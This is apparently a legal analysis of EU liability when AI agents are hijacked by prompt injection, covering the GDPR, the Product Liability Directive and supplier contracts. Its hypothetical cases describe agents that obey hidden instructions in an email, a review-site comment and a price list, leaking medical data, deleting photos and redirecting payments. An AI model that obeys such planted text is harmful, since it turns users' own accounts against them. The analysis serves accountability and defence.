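Under the EDPB's test, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain, after a short investigation, that a security incident has compromised personal data. The tests under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 are similar. If a processor reports the breach, the controller's time limit starts when it receives the report. In Valencia, the sequence might be as follows.

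| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March, 10 a.m. | The diagnoses leave | There is a breach, but nobody is aware of it |
| Monday 9 March, 9 a.m. | The integrator's engineers notice odd traffic | They must investigate promptly |
| Tuesday 10 March, 9 a.m. | They confirm that it contained the broker's data | The integrator is aware and must tell the broker |
| Tuesday 10 March, 3 p.m. | The integrator tells the broker | The broker is aware |
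| Friday 13 March, 3 p.m. | The 72 hours end | The broker must have notified the AEPD, if feasible |

The broker can send an incomplete notification on Friday and add details later. The contract may let the integrator notify the AEPD on the broker's behalf, which would save time if the same email had hit hundreds of customers, but the broker would still be responsible.

A sub-processor adds another step. If a model provider noticed the unusual traffic first, it would normally tell the integrator, which would then tell the broker. Delays in this process do not count against the broker's 72 hours, but they leave the employees exposed for longer, and an authority could fine a supplier for notifying late.

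The integrator might never have noticed the attack. Ravia explains that an attacker could also stop Copilot from citing the malicious email, so the user would see an ordinary answer with no suspicious sources. But under recital 87 of the GDPR, authorities should check whether a company had appropriate measures to establish immediately that a breach had taken place. An integrator that kept no record of what its assistant read and sent could therefore face a complaint about its security, even though its deadline for reporting had never begun.

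Article 34 also requires the broker to tell the people affected, without undue delay, when a breach is likely to result in a *high* risk to them. A criminal who has the employees' diagnoses almost certainly poses such a risk, so the broker must tell the 40 employees what happened, what the consequences may be and how they can protect themselves. The broker would be exempt if the stolen files were encrypted and the thief had no key, but an assistant has to read text to use it, so the copy it leaks will normally be readable. The broker must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

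### Fines for the customer and the supplier

Breaches of Articles 28, 32, 33 and 34 carry a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, the maximum is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. Security is also one of those principles, under Article 5(1)(f), so an authority can apply the higher maximum to a serious security failure. The GDPR has no lower maximum for small companies, though every fine must be proportionate.

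Authorities do fine processors. In April 2022, France's CNIL fined Dedalus Biologie €1.5 million after the medical data of nearly 500,000 people appeared online. The company supplied software to medical laboratories, and its failings included poor security and extracting more data than its customers had asked for.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. It held the same day that an authority may fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way that the controller could not reasonably be considered to have accepted. The broker could argue that it never accepted the transfer of diagnoses to a stranger. But that argument would not excuse its own mistakes, such as connecting the assistant to the medical files when nobody needed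 to ask it about them.

### What the employees must prove to get compensation

To get compensation under Article 82, the 40 employees must show that an infringement of the GDPR caused them damage. The leading case on attacks by outsiders is C-340/21, the ruling on Bulgaria's tax agency.

In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had published data from the agency's systems about more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data or blackmail her. A Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice for guidance, and it held that a leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The national court must examine the actual measures and the risks they were meant to address, and the controller must prove that the measures were appropriate. The controller does not escape liability merely because a third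 party caused the damage. It must prove that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can itself be non-material damage.

In an injection case, the burden of proof is probably the most valuable part of the ruling for claimants. The employees in Valencia cannot inspect the assistant or find out how well the integrator tested it. The broker has to produce that evidence, and it may lose if the integrator will not supply it. To meet its burden, the broker could show that it had checked the integrator's tests and restricted access to the medical files, and that these precautions could not reasonably have been expected to stop the attack.

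#### How much fear is enough

Later rulings have clarified what damage a claimant must show. In January 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an employee of the electronics chain Saturn had mistakenly handed a customer's papers to another person. The employee got them back within half an hour, and nobody had read them. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage. In June 2024, it ruled on a case in which a tax adviser had posted a couple's tax return to their old address. It accepted that fear could count as damage even without proof that an outsider had read the data, as long as the claimants proved the fear and its negative consequences.

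That October, the court held that even a short loss of control over data can count as damage, even if it has no further tangible consequences. In September 2025, it confirmed that feelings such as fear or annoyance can also count if the claimant proves them. The damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but compensation only covers the loss and does not punish the company.

An employee whose diagnosis went to an attacker's server has a much stronger claim than the customer in Saturn. If no data left through EchoLeak, an employee would have no comparable claim, because they would not have lost control of their data. Their alarm at discovering that Copilot could have leaked a medical file would be close to the hypothetical risk the court rejected.

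The compensation may be modest. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for loss of control alone over data that strangers had collected from Facebook. Diagnoses are more sensitive than telephone numbers, so the employees in Valencia might get more. Even at €500 each, the broker would owe only €20,000. But if the same flaw exposed 100,000 people at many companies, the total at that rate would be €50 million.

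### When the processor pays

The employees can sue the integrator directly, but their case is harder to make. Under Article 82(2), a processor is liable only if it breached the duties the GDPR places specifically on processors, or if it acted "outside or contrary to lawful instructions of the controller". Security under Article 32 is one of those duties, so an integrator with poor defences can be liable. The model provider can be liable on the same terms if it is a sub-processor, but it is not liable under Article 82 if it never handled the data.

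The employees could also make a more ambitious claim based on the words about instructions. The broker had never told the assistant to send diagnoses to a stranger, so they could argue that the integrator acted outside the broker's instructions, however good its security was. If a court agreed, integrators that host their agents would be liable for many more hijackings.

The argument is ingenious but probably wrong. A hosting company does not act outside its instructions when an attacker copies files from its server, and it should not matter whether the attacker used a stolen password or injected text. Dedalus was different because the company itself had extracted too much data. The employees' best reply is that in a hijacking the integrator's own software transfers the data. But treating that transfer as the integrator's act would make its liability depend on how the attacker got in, and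 would leave little purpose for the rule that a successful attack does not prove poor security.

#### Recourse between the companies

If the broker and the integrator are both responsible for the damage, Article 82(4) makes each liable for all of it. The employees can collect the full €20,000 from whichever company is easier to sue, usually the broker, their employer. If the broker pays, it can recover the integrator's share under Article 82(5), which would be €14,000 if a court found the integrator 70% responsible. A cap in the contract between the companies might affect the broker's claim against the integrator, but it cannot reduce what either company owes the employees.

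The outcome is less certain if only the integrator was at fault. If the broker chose its supplier carefully and kept the assistant's access as narrow as it could, it might prove that it was in no way responsible. The employees would then have to seek compensation from the integrator.

The Court of Justice weakened that defence in April 2024, when it held that a company cannot escape liability just by showing that someone acting under its authority had ignored its instructions. The case concerned the company's own staff, but the court relied on Article 29, which also mentions processors. If the court extends the rule to processors, a controller could seldom avoid paying by blaming its supplier, and the right of recourse would matter more. This would serve the GDPR's aim of sparing victims from working out which company failed, but it would be hard on small customers of very large suppliers.

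### The proposal to report fewer breaches

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's rules on notifying authorities as part of its Digital Omnibus. The package's GDPR amendments are still under negotiation, unlike its amendments to the AI Act.

| | Law today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches to report to the authority | All, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Only those likely to result in a high risk | Only those likely to result in a high risk, in the draft of June 2026 |
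| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | Longer than today |
| Where to report | The national data protection authority | A single EU entry point, run by ENISA | A national entry point in each member state |

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, nearly settled its position in June. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments reached agreement on 21 October. DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) says they want to extend deadlines and change which breaches companies must report.

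The governments differ most clearly from the Commission on where companies would report incidents. They prefer national portals that fit each country's laws, White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They would add an EU-level information point and more uniform rules for cross-border incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Industry groups had instead called for one harmonised mechanism, aligned with NIS2, to replace 27 contact points, in FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026). A national portal would still help a company that has to report one hijacking under several laws in the same country, but it would help much less if the hijacking affected customers in ten countries.

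Unlike the Council, Parliament has no position yet. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June that includes cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Citing the news site netzpolitik.org, Cornelißen expects Parliament to decide in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that.

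#### What the change would mean for hijacked agents

The higher threshold would make no difference in the Valencia case, because the leak of diagnoses is high-risk under either rule. It would matter if the assistant had sent only the names and work addresses of 30 business contacts. Today the broker would probably have to report that leak, since a criminal could use the list for fraudulent emails. Under the proposal, the broker would probably only have to record it internally. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would still require controllers to document every breach and assess its risk.

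This would spare authorities much routine work. The AEPD alone received more than 2,700 notifications in 2025. But small leaks may be the first sign that attackers have found wording that works on a popular assistant, and a record in a broker's own files would not warn anyone else. Authorities could ask to see such records, but they would first need a reason to.

The June draft would also extend the duty of data protection by design and by default to processors, within the limits of their own obligations. Article 25 now places that duty only on controllers, so the broker is responsible for the design of an assistant it cannot change. The amendment would let an authority hold the integrator directly responsible for, say, connecting every folder by default. For agents, this could be more useful than any of the changes to reporting.

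None of this is law yet, so a company that discovers a hijacking today must still report it to its national data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

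## Product liability when a consumer's agent is hijacked

The GDPR requires compensation only when there has been an infringement, and a company can defend itself by proving that its security was appropriate. A consumer whose agent destroys her files can also seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage that defective products cause to people, even if no one was at fault.

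In this hypothetical case, Jana Brandt, a teacher in Leipzig, subscribes in March 2027 to a personal agent that an integrator launched that January. She connects it to her family's photo storage, email and bank account, then asks it to find a campsite in Brittany. On a review site, the agent reads a comment in which a stranger has hidden instructions to delete the user's photos, empty the recycle bin and pay a €1,900 "deposit" into a foreign account. The agent follows them. Jana pays a recovery company €600, and it retrieves about half of the photos from an old laptop.

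### Which losses count

Article 6 covers only harm to people, property and private data. The table shows how it applies to the Brandts' losses and to some other losses that a similar attack could cause.

| Loss | Recoverable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The €600 recovery bill | Yes | The cost of restoring private data counts |
| The photos that nobody could recover | Perhaps in part | The destruction counts, but national law determines how to value it |
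| Photos that the family can download again for free | No | There is no material loss |
| Wedding pictures that Jana's husband took for clients | No | They are professional data |
| The €1,900 | No | It is pure economic loss |
| An address book that the agent sent to the stranger | No | A leak is a matter for the GDPR |
| Depression that a doctor diagnoses after the attack | Yes | Medically recognised psychological harm is personal injury |
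| A pipe that bursts because the agent turned off the heating | Yes | It is damage to the family's home |

The directive's exclusion for professional use is stricter for data than for property. The directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, so it covers a laptop that Jana's husband uses for both work and films. But it excludes any data used professionally, even if the family uses them too. A court would presumably apply this file by file, so the holiday pictures would still be covered even if a wedding album on the same laptop was used for work.

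The family may get nothing for its greatest loss, the sentimental value of its photos. The directive leaves compensation for non-material harm to national law. The German Civil Code allows it only in listed cases, such as injury to body or health, and sentimental value is not one of them. French courts award moral damages more freely and might compensate the family for losing the last pictures of a grandparent.

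Jana needs a legal basis other than the directive to recover the €1,900. Even if she argued that the money was her property, Article 6 covers property that a defective product damages or destroys, and the money still exists in someone else's account. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also concludes that lost money is outside the directive. The result might be different if the stranger had encrypted the photos and charged her €1,900 for the key, because the payment would then look like a cost of restoring data.

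### Why an agent in the cloud is a product

European manufacturers have been liable without fault for defective products since a 1985 directive. If a defect in a kettle injures someone, the maker cannot escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares a company that sells an AI tool under the new rules to the maker of a kettle. The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

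Lawyers long disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new definition of a product expressly includes it, whether people install it or use it over a network (recital 13). Jana's agent is therefore a product even if she only uses it in a browser, where the Cyber Resilience Act would normally not apply. But information is not a product, so the review site is not a manufacturer merely because it displayed the stranger's comment.

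An agent offered for free is still covered if a company supplies it commercially. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A hobbyist who publishes open-source code outside any business is exempt, even if an integrator builds that code into a commercial agent. The integrator is then liable for defects in the code.

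The directive originally applied to products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", while the old law covered those from before that date. On a literal reading, neither law covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

The date is harder to apply to an agent that an integrator launched in 2025 and still sells. Each physical item counts separately, so a kettle of an old design falls under the new law if the maker first supplies that kettle in 2027. Hosted software has no separate items. The integrator could argue that it placed a single product on the market in 2025, and a new subscriber could reply that each subscription is a new supply. A substantial modification after that date would probably bring the agent under the new law,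 because recital 40 treats modified software as placed on the market when the change is made. An update that let the agent make payments could well count as a substantial modification if the integrator's original risk assessment had not foreseen it.

### Which countries have transposed the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The table gives the position reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which the law firm Reed Smith published less than four months before the deadline.

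| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

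Germany has since joined the first group. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), its parliament passed the necessary law in October, and the law applies from 9 December. Reed Smith expected Slovakia and the Netherlands to follow in the autumn. Austria published a draft for consultation until 12 November, but Januschewsky found that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

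In a country that is late in transposing the directive, a consumer cannot sue the integrator under the directive itself. The court would apply the old national rules and interpret them in line with the directive as far as their wording allowed. The consumer could also seek compensation from the state for its delay, but few people would do that to recover €600.

### Whether the agent was defective

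Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter whether Jana had ever heard of injection. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several of them favour her:

- **Foreseeable use.** Reading strangers' web pages while connected to private accounts is exactly what a personal agent is for. Foreseeable use also includes predictable carelessness, such as approving a request without reading it properly.
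- **Presentation.** If the integrator advertised an agent that people could leave to run their household, it raised their expectations. A warning in the manual that web pages may contain malicious text cannot make an otherwise defective agent safe.
- **Connected products.** The integrator had to consider how the agent would work with other services, including a photo store that carries out deletions immediately.
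- **Cybersecurity.** Recital 32 confirms that a vulnerability can make a product defective.

The integrator would answer that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that resists every injection. It could add that, under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. But as with the security duties, an unavoidable weakness in the model does not excuse a lack of limits around it, just as knowing that a chainsaw can kick back does not stop buyers from expecting a chain brake.

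An agent seems defective by that standard if a comment on a review site can make it permanently erase an archive without confirmation. It would be much harder to call the agent defective if the integrator had kept deleted photos for 30 days and asked Jana to confirm the deletion, but the attacker had disguised the deletion as a routine removal of duplicates.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that defects will be hard to prove in complex systems that adapt. Adaptation is a lesser problem here, since the agent may not have changed since its launch. The court has to decide how much damage a foreseeable attack should be able to do. This is a question about the agent's design, and the court can answer it without understanding how the model works.

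One successful claim could also help other customers. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that if pacemakers in a series have a potential defect, a court may treat every pacemaker in the series as defective. Recital 30 extends this idea to products in general. Copies of an agent are identical, unlike pacemakers, but the integrator could object that customers connect different accounts and choose different settings.

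### Obtaining evidence and using the presumptions

Jana has a record of her conversation with the agent, but the integrator has the logs. Under Article 9 of the EU directive, she can ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She could request a record of what the agent read and did that evening, the results of the integrator's injection tests, and documents explaining why the agent could delete an archive without confirmation.

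The court can make the integrator compile scattered records into a new document that Jana can understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict access to trade secrets. Reed Smith warns companies that they may have to disclose advice from in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as privileged. The integrator can also ask for evidence from Jana, such as her settings. The directive does not harmonise disclosure by third parties, so she may have to sue the model provider too to get its test results.

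Article 10 then contains five presumptions, all of which the integrator can rebut.

| What Jana shows | What the court presumes | How useful it is here |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Very, if the integrator withholds its logs |
| The agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this damage | A defect | Little in 2027 |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | Arguable |
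| The agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Very |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | Probably the best fallback |

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Jana asked for a campsite and lost her photos, which many people would consider just as obvious a malfunction. The integrator would reply that its software ran as written and that a criminal manipulated it. This presumption is for cases where the defect is undisputed, so relying on it would be risky for her.

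Jana would have a better chance with the presumption for excessive difficulties. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology, and she would not need to explain how the agent works or why that makes her case hard to prove. She would still have to show that a defect is likely. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold for difficulty than the directive. Member states generally cannot make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, so the courts may have to decide whether the lower threshold is allowed.

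#### The presumption from a breach of safety rules

To use this presumption, Jana needs a rule that applies to her agent and is meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply, because a household agent is not high-risk. The GDPR's security duty concerns how an organisation handles personal data, so it is probably not a product safety requirement. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products and mentions protection against malicious outsiders, but its purpose is to protect health and safety. It would therefore help someone injured by a hijacked heating system more than someone who lost photos.

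Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act fits much better, since it requires stored data to be protected against changes the user has not authorised. But an agent launched in January 2027 will not have to meet it unless the integrator substantially modifies the agent after the annex takes effect in December 2027. Even with a newer agent, if the same comment caused two neighbours to lose their photos in 2028, the one who had installed the desktop version could normally rely on the presumption, but the one who used the website could not.

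An integrator cannot disclose logs it never made. Recital 46 treats the lack of a logging function as grounds for presuming a defect only if EU or national law requires that function. Annex I will require products to record relevant internal activity, including changes to data. Until it applies, an integrator that keeps poor logs may be better placed than one that keeps good logs and has to hand them over. Jana could still argue that the missing records make her case excessively difficult to prove.

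### Why the attacker's crime does not reduce the claim

Under Article 13(1), the stranger's intent to cause damage does not reduce the integrator's liability. Recital 55 gives a nearly identical example, in which someone exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability that makes a product less safe than the public may expect. Jana can claim all her recoverable losses from the integrator, which can then pursue the stranger if anyone identifies them.

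The rule applies only once the court has found a defect, so it does not make the integrator liable for every criminal attack. If the agent had been as safe as the public is entitled to expect and an exceptional attack had still succeeded, the Brandts would have no claim under the directive.

Jana's own conduct can reduce her compensation. A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* explains that in Germany this may happen if a person fails to install a security update that the manufacturer has provided. This rarely arises with a hosted agent, because the integrator updates it. The parties are more likely to dispute whether Jana was at fault for switching off confirmations. The integrator would have a fair argument if she had ignored a clear warning, but a weak one if the agent had repeatedly prompted her to switch them off for convenience. Connecting the photo storage was not careless,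 since the product was made to work with it.

### When the model provider is liable too

The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and "related services", meaning digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A language model that the agent calls over an interface fits that description. The model must also be within the integrator's control, which requires only that the integrator supplied the model or agreed to its integration. This is another difference from the Cyber Resilience Act, under which another company's general-purpose model is usually an outside service.

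The integrator is liable when a defective model in its agent causes damage. Under Article 8, the model provider is also liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective. Jana would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A general tendency to follow injected text may not be enough when every competitor's model shares it. Her case would be stronger if this model were far easier to hijack than others, or if the provider had advertised a resistance to hijacking that the model lacked.

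Even then, the provider has a defence if the agent's defect is attributable to the integrator's design or instructions. In Jana's case, the provider would point out that the integrator allowed permanent deletion without confirmation. This defence is persuasive and makes the integrator the more obvious defendant in most hijackings. It would be weaker if the integrator had added sensible limits and the model had helped the attacker get around them.

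Some agents let users connect a model of their choice. Under recital 18, the integrator does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. The model may then be outside the integrator's control, and a user it harms would have to claim from the model provider, if the model is itself a product. The agent itself could still be defective, for example because its permissions were set carelessly.

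#### Joint liability and recourse

If both companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets Jana recover the full amount from either. She does not have to work out how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the permissions. Article 15 prohibits both companies from using their terms of service to limit what they owe her.

The company that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that no legal regime yet apportions responsibility along the chain from model provider to deploying firm, and that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such. Because liability is joint, the victim does not need to work out each company's share, but the companies do. One special rule in the directive lets an integrator agree to waive its right of recourse against a micro or small enterprise that supplied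 defective software, though the waiver does not affect the injured person.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, so that a company can be held liable for failures in the layer it controls. This would work for an outage or a corrupted data set. It is less suited to injection, where the damage often involves more than one layer, as when a model follows an injected comment and a tool permits the resulting deletion.

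If both companies are outside the EU, Jana can sue an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, but a company that sells online directly to consumers may have neither. If no liable company in the EU can be found, she can ask a distributor to identify one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month. The same can apply to an app store, but only if an average consumer would believe that the store itself or a trader under its control supplied the agent.

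Few people would sue anyone over €600. But the comment on the review site could have hijacked thousands of agents, and the directive allows someone to claim on behalf of several injured people. An insurer that has compensated a family can also take over its claim.

### A defect that appeared after the launch

Suppose the integrator proves that its agent resisted every known attack in January 2027, and that the wording in the comment first appeared in May. Article 11 generally exempts a manufacturer if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This exemption protects the maker of an ordinary kettle if someone damages the kettle later.

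The exemption does not apply if the defect results from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a hosted agent means throughout its life. The integrator therefore cannot rely on good test results from January if the agent had become unsafe by May. The integrator also cannot rely on the exemption if it agreed to receive model updates and the model provider replaces the model with one that is easier to hijack.

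If the agent runs on Jana's computer and she ignores a security update, the integrator is less likely to be liable, because it has no control over whether she installs the update. Jana has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, although a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

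### Whether injection can be a development risk

Article 11 also includes the "development-risk defence", under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the integrator's own ignorance is irrelevant.

The defence concerns whether anyone could discover the defect. An integrator that launched an agent in 2027 could not plausibly claim that injection was undiscoverable, because it had been public knowledge for years. The integrator could argue more narrowly that nobody could have predicted the particular wording in the comment, but that wording does not matter if the defect is that text from a stranger can trigger a permanent deletion.

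German case law under the old directive supports this view. In 1995, the Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence in a case about a mineral-water bottle that had exploded and injured a child, even though inspections could not find every hairline crack. The industry knew such cracks occurred. In a 2009 case about airbags, the court considered whether the general risk of the chosen design was recognisable, not whether the specific fault was. An integrator that knows about injection but cannot prevent every instance is in much the same position as the bottler.

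The defence could still apply to a new kind of attack that no accessible research had described, but it might not last long. Article 11 refers to knowledge at launch "or" during the period of control, and an integrator would prefer the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a company that keeps updating its agent must also keep up with new research.

The directive lets member states depart from this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. A Finnish family could therefore recover damages even if nobody had foreseen this kind of attack, provided the court found the agent defective.

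## Losses between companies and the proposals for an AI liability law

A company that loses money when a stranger hijacks its agent cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only natural persons can. Who bears the loss depends mainly on the company's contract with its supplier. Where there is no contract, it depends on national fault-based liability rules.

Suppose a furniture wholesaler in Bremen pays an integrator in Munich €5,000 a month for an agent that processes invoices. An emailed price list contains a hidden instruction, addressed to any AI system that handles payments, to change the bank details of the wholesaler's largest supplier. The agent makes the change and over the next three weeks pays €2 million into the attacker's account. The wholesaler still owes the supplier, so it has to pay twice. Lawyers call this a pure economic loss because it does not follow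 from injury or damage to property.

### What model providers promise their business customers

The model provider accepts little of this risk in its contract with the integrator. The table summarises the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, which covers companies that build on its models.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise OpenAI supplies it "as is" |
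| Input and output | The customer is responsible for all input and for all use of the output |
| Cap on liability | The fees the customer paid in the twelve months before the event |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Neither side pays them, with some exceptions |
| OpenAI's indemnity | Covers lawsuits alleging that the service infringes intellectual property |
| Customer's indemnity | Covers lawsuits related to the customer's application or content |

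OpenAI has since replaced this version, but its terms still excluded indirect losses in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic excludes indirect losses too, and that the model provider Cohere also caps its liability at twelve months' fees.

The term on input matters most for injection. When the agent passes the stranger's price list to the model, the hidden sentence becomes part of the input, and the integrator is responsible for the input. The integrator could object that a stranger wrote the sentence, but OpenAI also disclaims liability for third-party content and for security failures that such content causes.

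The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the indemnities. If a third party sued OpenAI over the integrator's agent, the integrator might therefore have to cover OpenAI's costs without limit, while its own claims against OpenAI would normally be capped at a year's fees. If OpenAI breaches its promised security measures, the exclusion of indirect losses no longer applies, but the cap still does.

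The wholesaler cannot rely on this contract, because it expressly gives no rights to third parties. For customers in the European Economic Area, Irish law governs the contract, and most disputes go to arbitration.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, directly address OpenAI's personal agents, called "dots", and related features. The customer is responsible for what the agents do and share on its behalf and for any transactions they make. It must set limits, review the agents' actions and provide oversight appropriate to the possible consequences. Neither document mentions injection by name, but a customer that let an agent pay €2 million without review would have trouble claiming its oversight was appropriate.

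### What integrators pass on to their customers

Integrators have started to write similar terms. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes terms from the software company Docker that disclaim liability for anything an AI agent does, whether or not the action was authorised or foreseeable, and require customers to defend Docker against third-party claims arising from the agent's actions. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and other generated media, disclaims liability for output from outside providers, although it relies on several companies' models. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the clauses it quotes are clear enough.

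Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, takes a more moderate approach. As PromptArmor reads Splunk's terms, customers must review and approve what its agents do, but Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features, gross negligence and breaking its explicit promises. Under a contract like that, the wholesaler could argue that an agent is defective if it changes a supplier's bank details because of a sentence in a price list.

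Suppliers have a reasonable case for caps. A company that charges €60,000 a year cannot insure every payment its customers make, especially when one well-worded email could hijack hundreds of agents in the same week. The customer also decides which accounts to connect. But a low cap gives the integrator little financial reason to add a confirmation step that only it can build.

### A €2 million loss and a €60,000 cap

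If the wholesaler's contract with the integrator follows OpenAI's pattern and a year's fees are €60,000, the table shows how the €2 million would divide, excluding interest and legal costs.

| Situation | Integrator pays | Wholesaler keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator did not breach the contract | €0 | €2,000,000 |
| It breached the contract, and the cap applies | €60,000 | €1,940,000 |
| It was grossly negligent, so the cap does not apply | €2,000,000 | €0 |
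| The same, but the wholesaler was 30% at fault | €1,400,000 | €600,000 |

In the second row, the integrator pays 3% of the loss. The wholesaler's share of the fault would not change that amount, because even 70% of the loss is far above the cap. A new customer would recover less, because if the attack came two months into the contract, the wholesaler would have paid only €10,000 in fees, and that would be the cap. OpenAI's version also limits a party's total liability under the agreement, so a second hijacking might not entitle the customer to a second payment.

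The integrator may try to recover its €60,000 from the model provider. It would have to identify a promise that the provider broke, but a model that sometimes follows injected text may still match its documentation, so the integrator will probably bear the loss itself.

#### When a court can set the cap aside

A German court might not apply the cap. Under sections 305 to 310 of the German Civil Code, courts can strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses. A supplier cannot use standard terms to avoid liability for gross negligence. If it carelessly breaches an essential duty, it can limit its liability only to the foreseeable damage typical of that kind of contract. Losing money to the wrong account is foreseeable and typical damage for a payment agent to cause, so a cap of one year's fees looks vulnerable. A court that struck out the clause would not replace it with a higher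 cap, so the integrator would owe the full loss caused by its fault, less any share attributable to the wholesaler.

The integrator can avoid this outcome by genuinely negotiating the cap with the wholesaler, and a foreign supplier can avoid it by choosing another country's law for the contract. Irish law lets businesses exclude even the implied duty to perform a service with skill and care, if they do so expressly. Two customers in Bremen with the same loss and the same cap could therefore recover very different amounts, depending on which country's law governs their contracts.

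French courts ask whether a liability cap deprives the supplier's essential obligation of its substance. In 2010, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a cap that protected Oracle after a software project failed at the car-parts maker Faurecia. Faurecia had negotiated a discount in return for accepting the risk, which counted in Oracle's favour. A wholesaler that accepted a cap online without negotiating would have a better argument against it than Faurecia had.

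### Banks that leave the loss with the customer

The wholesaler might also try to recover the money from its bank. Some American banks have tried to rule this out. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, governed by New York law, make anyone who deploys an AI agent responsible for its actions and errors, including when it "exceeds the authority you gave it", as a hijacked agent does. A customer could argue that the clause covers mistakes in carrying out the customer's own instructions, not a stranger's. The terms also state that they do not reduce the bank's obligations to clients under applicable law.

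JPMorgan's terms require any agent used on its systems to identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. PromptArmor points out that nobody can guarantee that a language model will answer truthfully, so a customer may breach the terms without knowing it.

JPMorgan warned on 13 October 2026 that customers would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, ActuIA reports. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors the same day that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). The bank still lets customers share data through authorised open banking providers. Two more large banks had taken a similar position by late November (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI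 agent use by customers*, says the warning covers agents that are hacked as well as agents that make mistakes.

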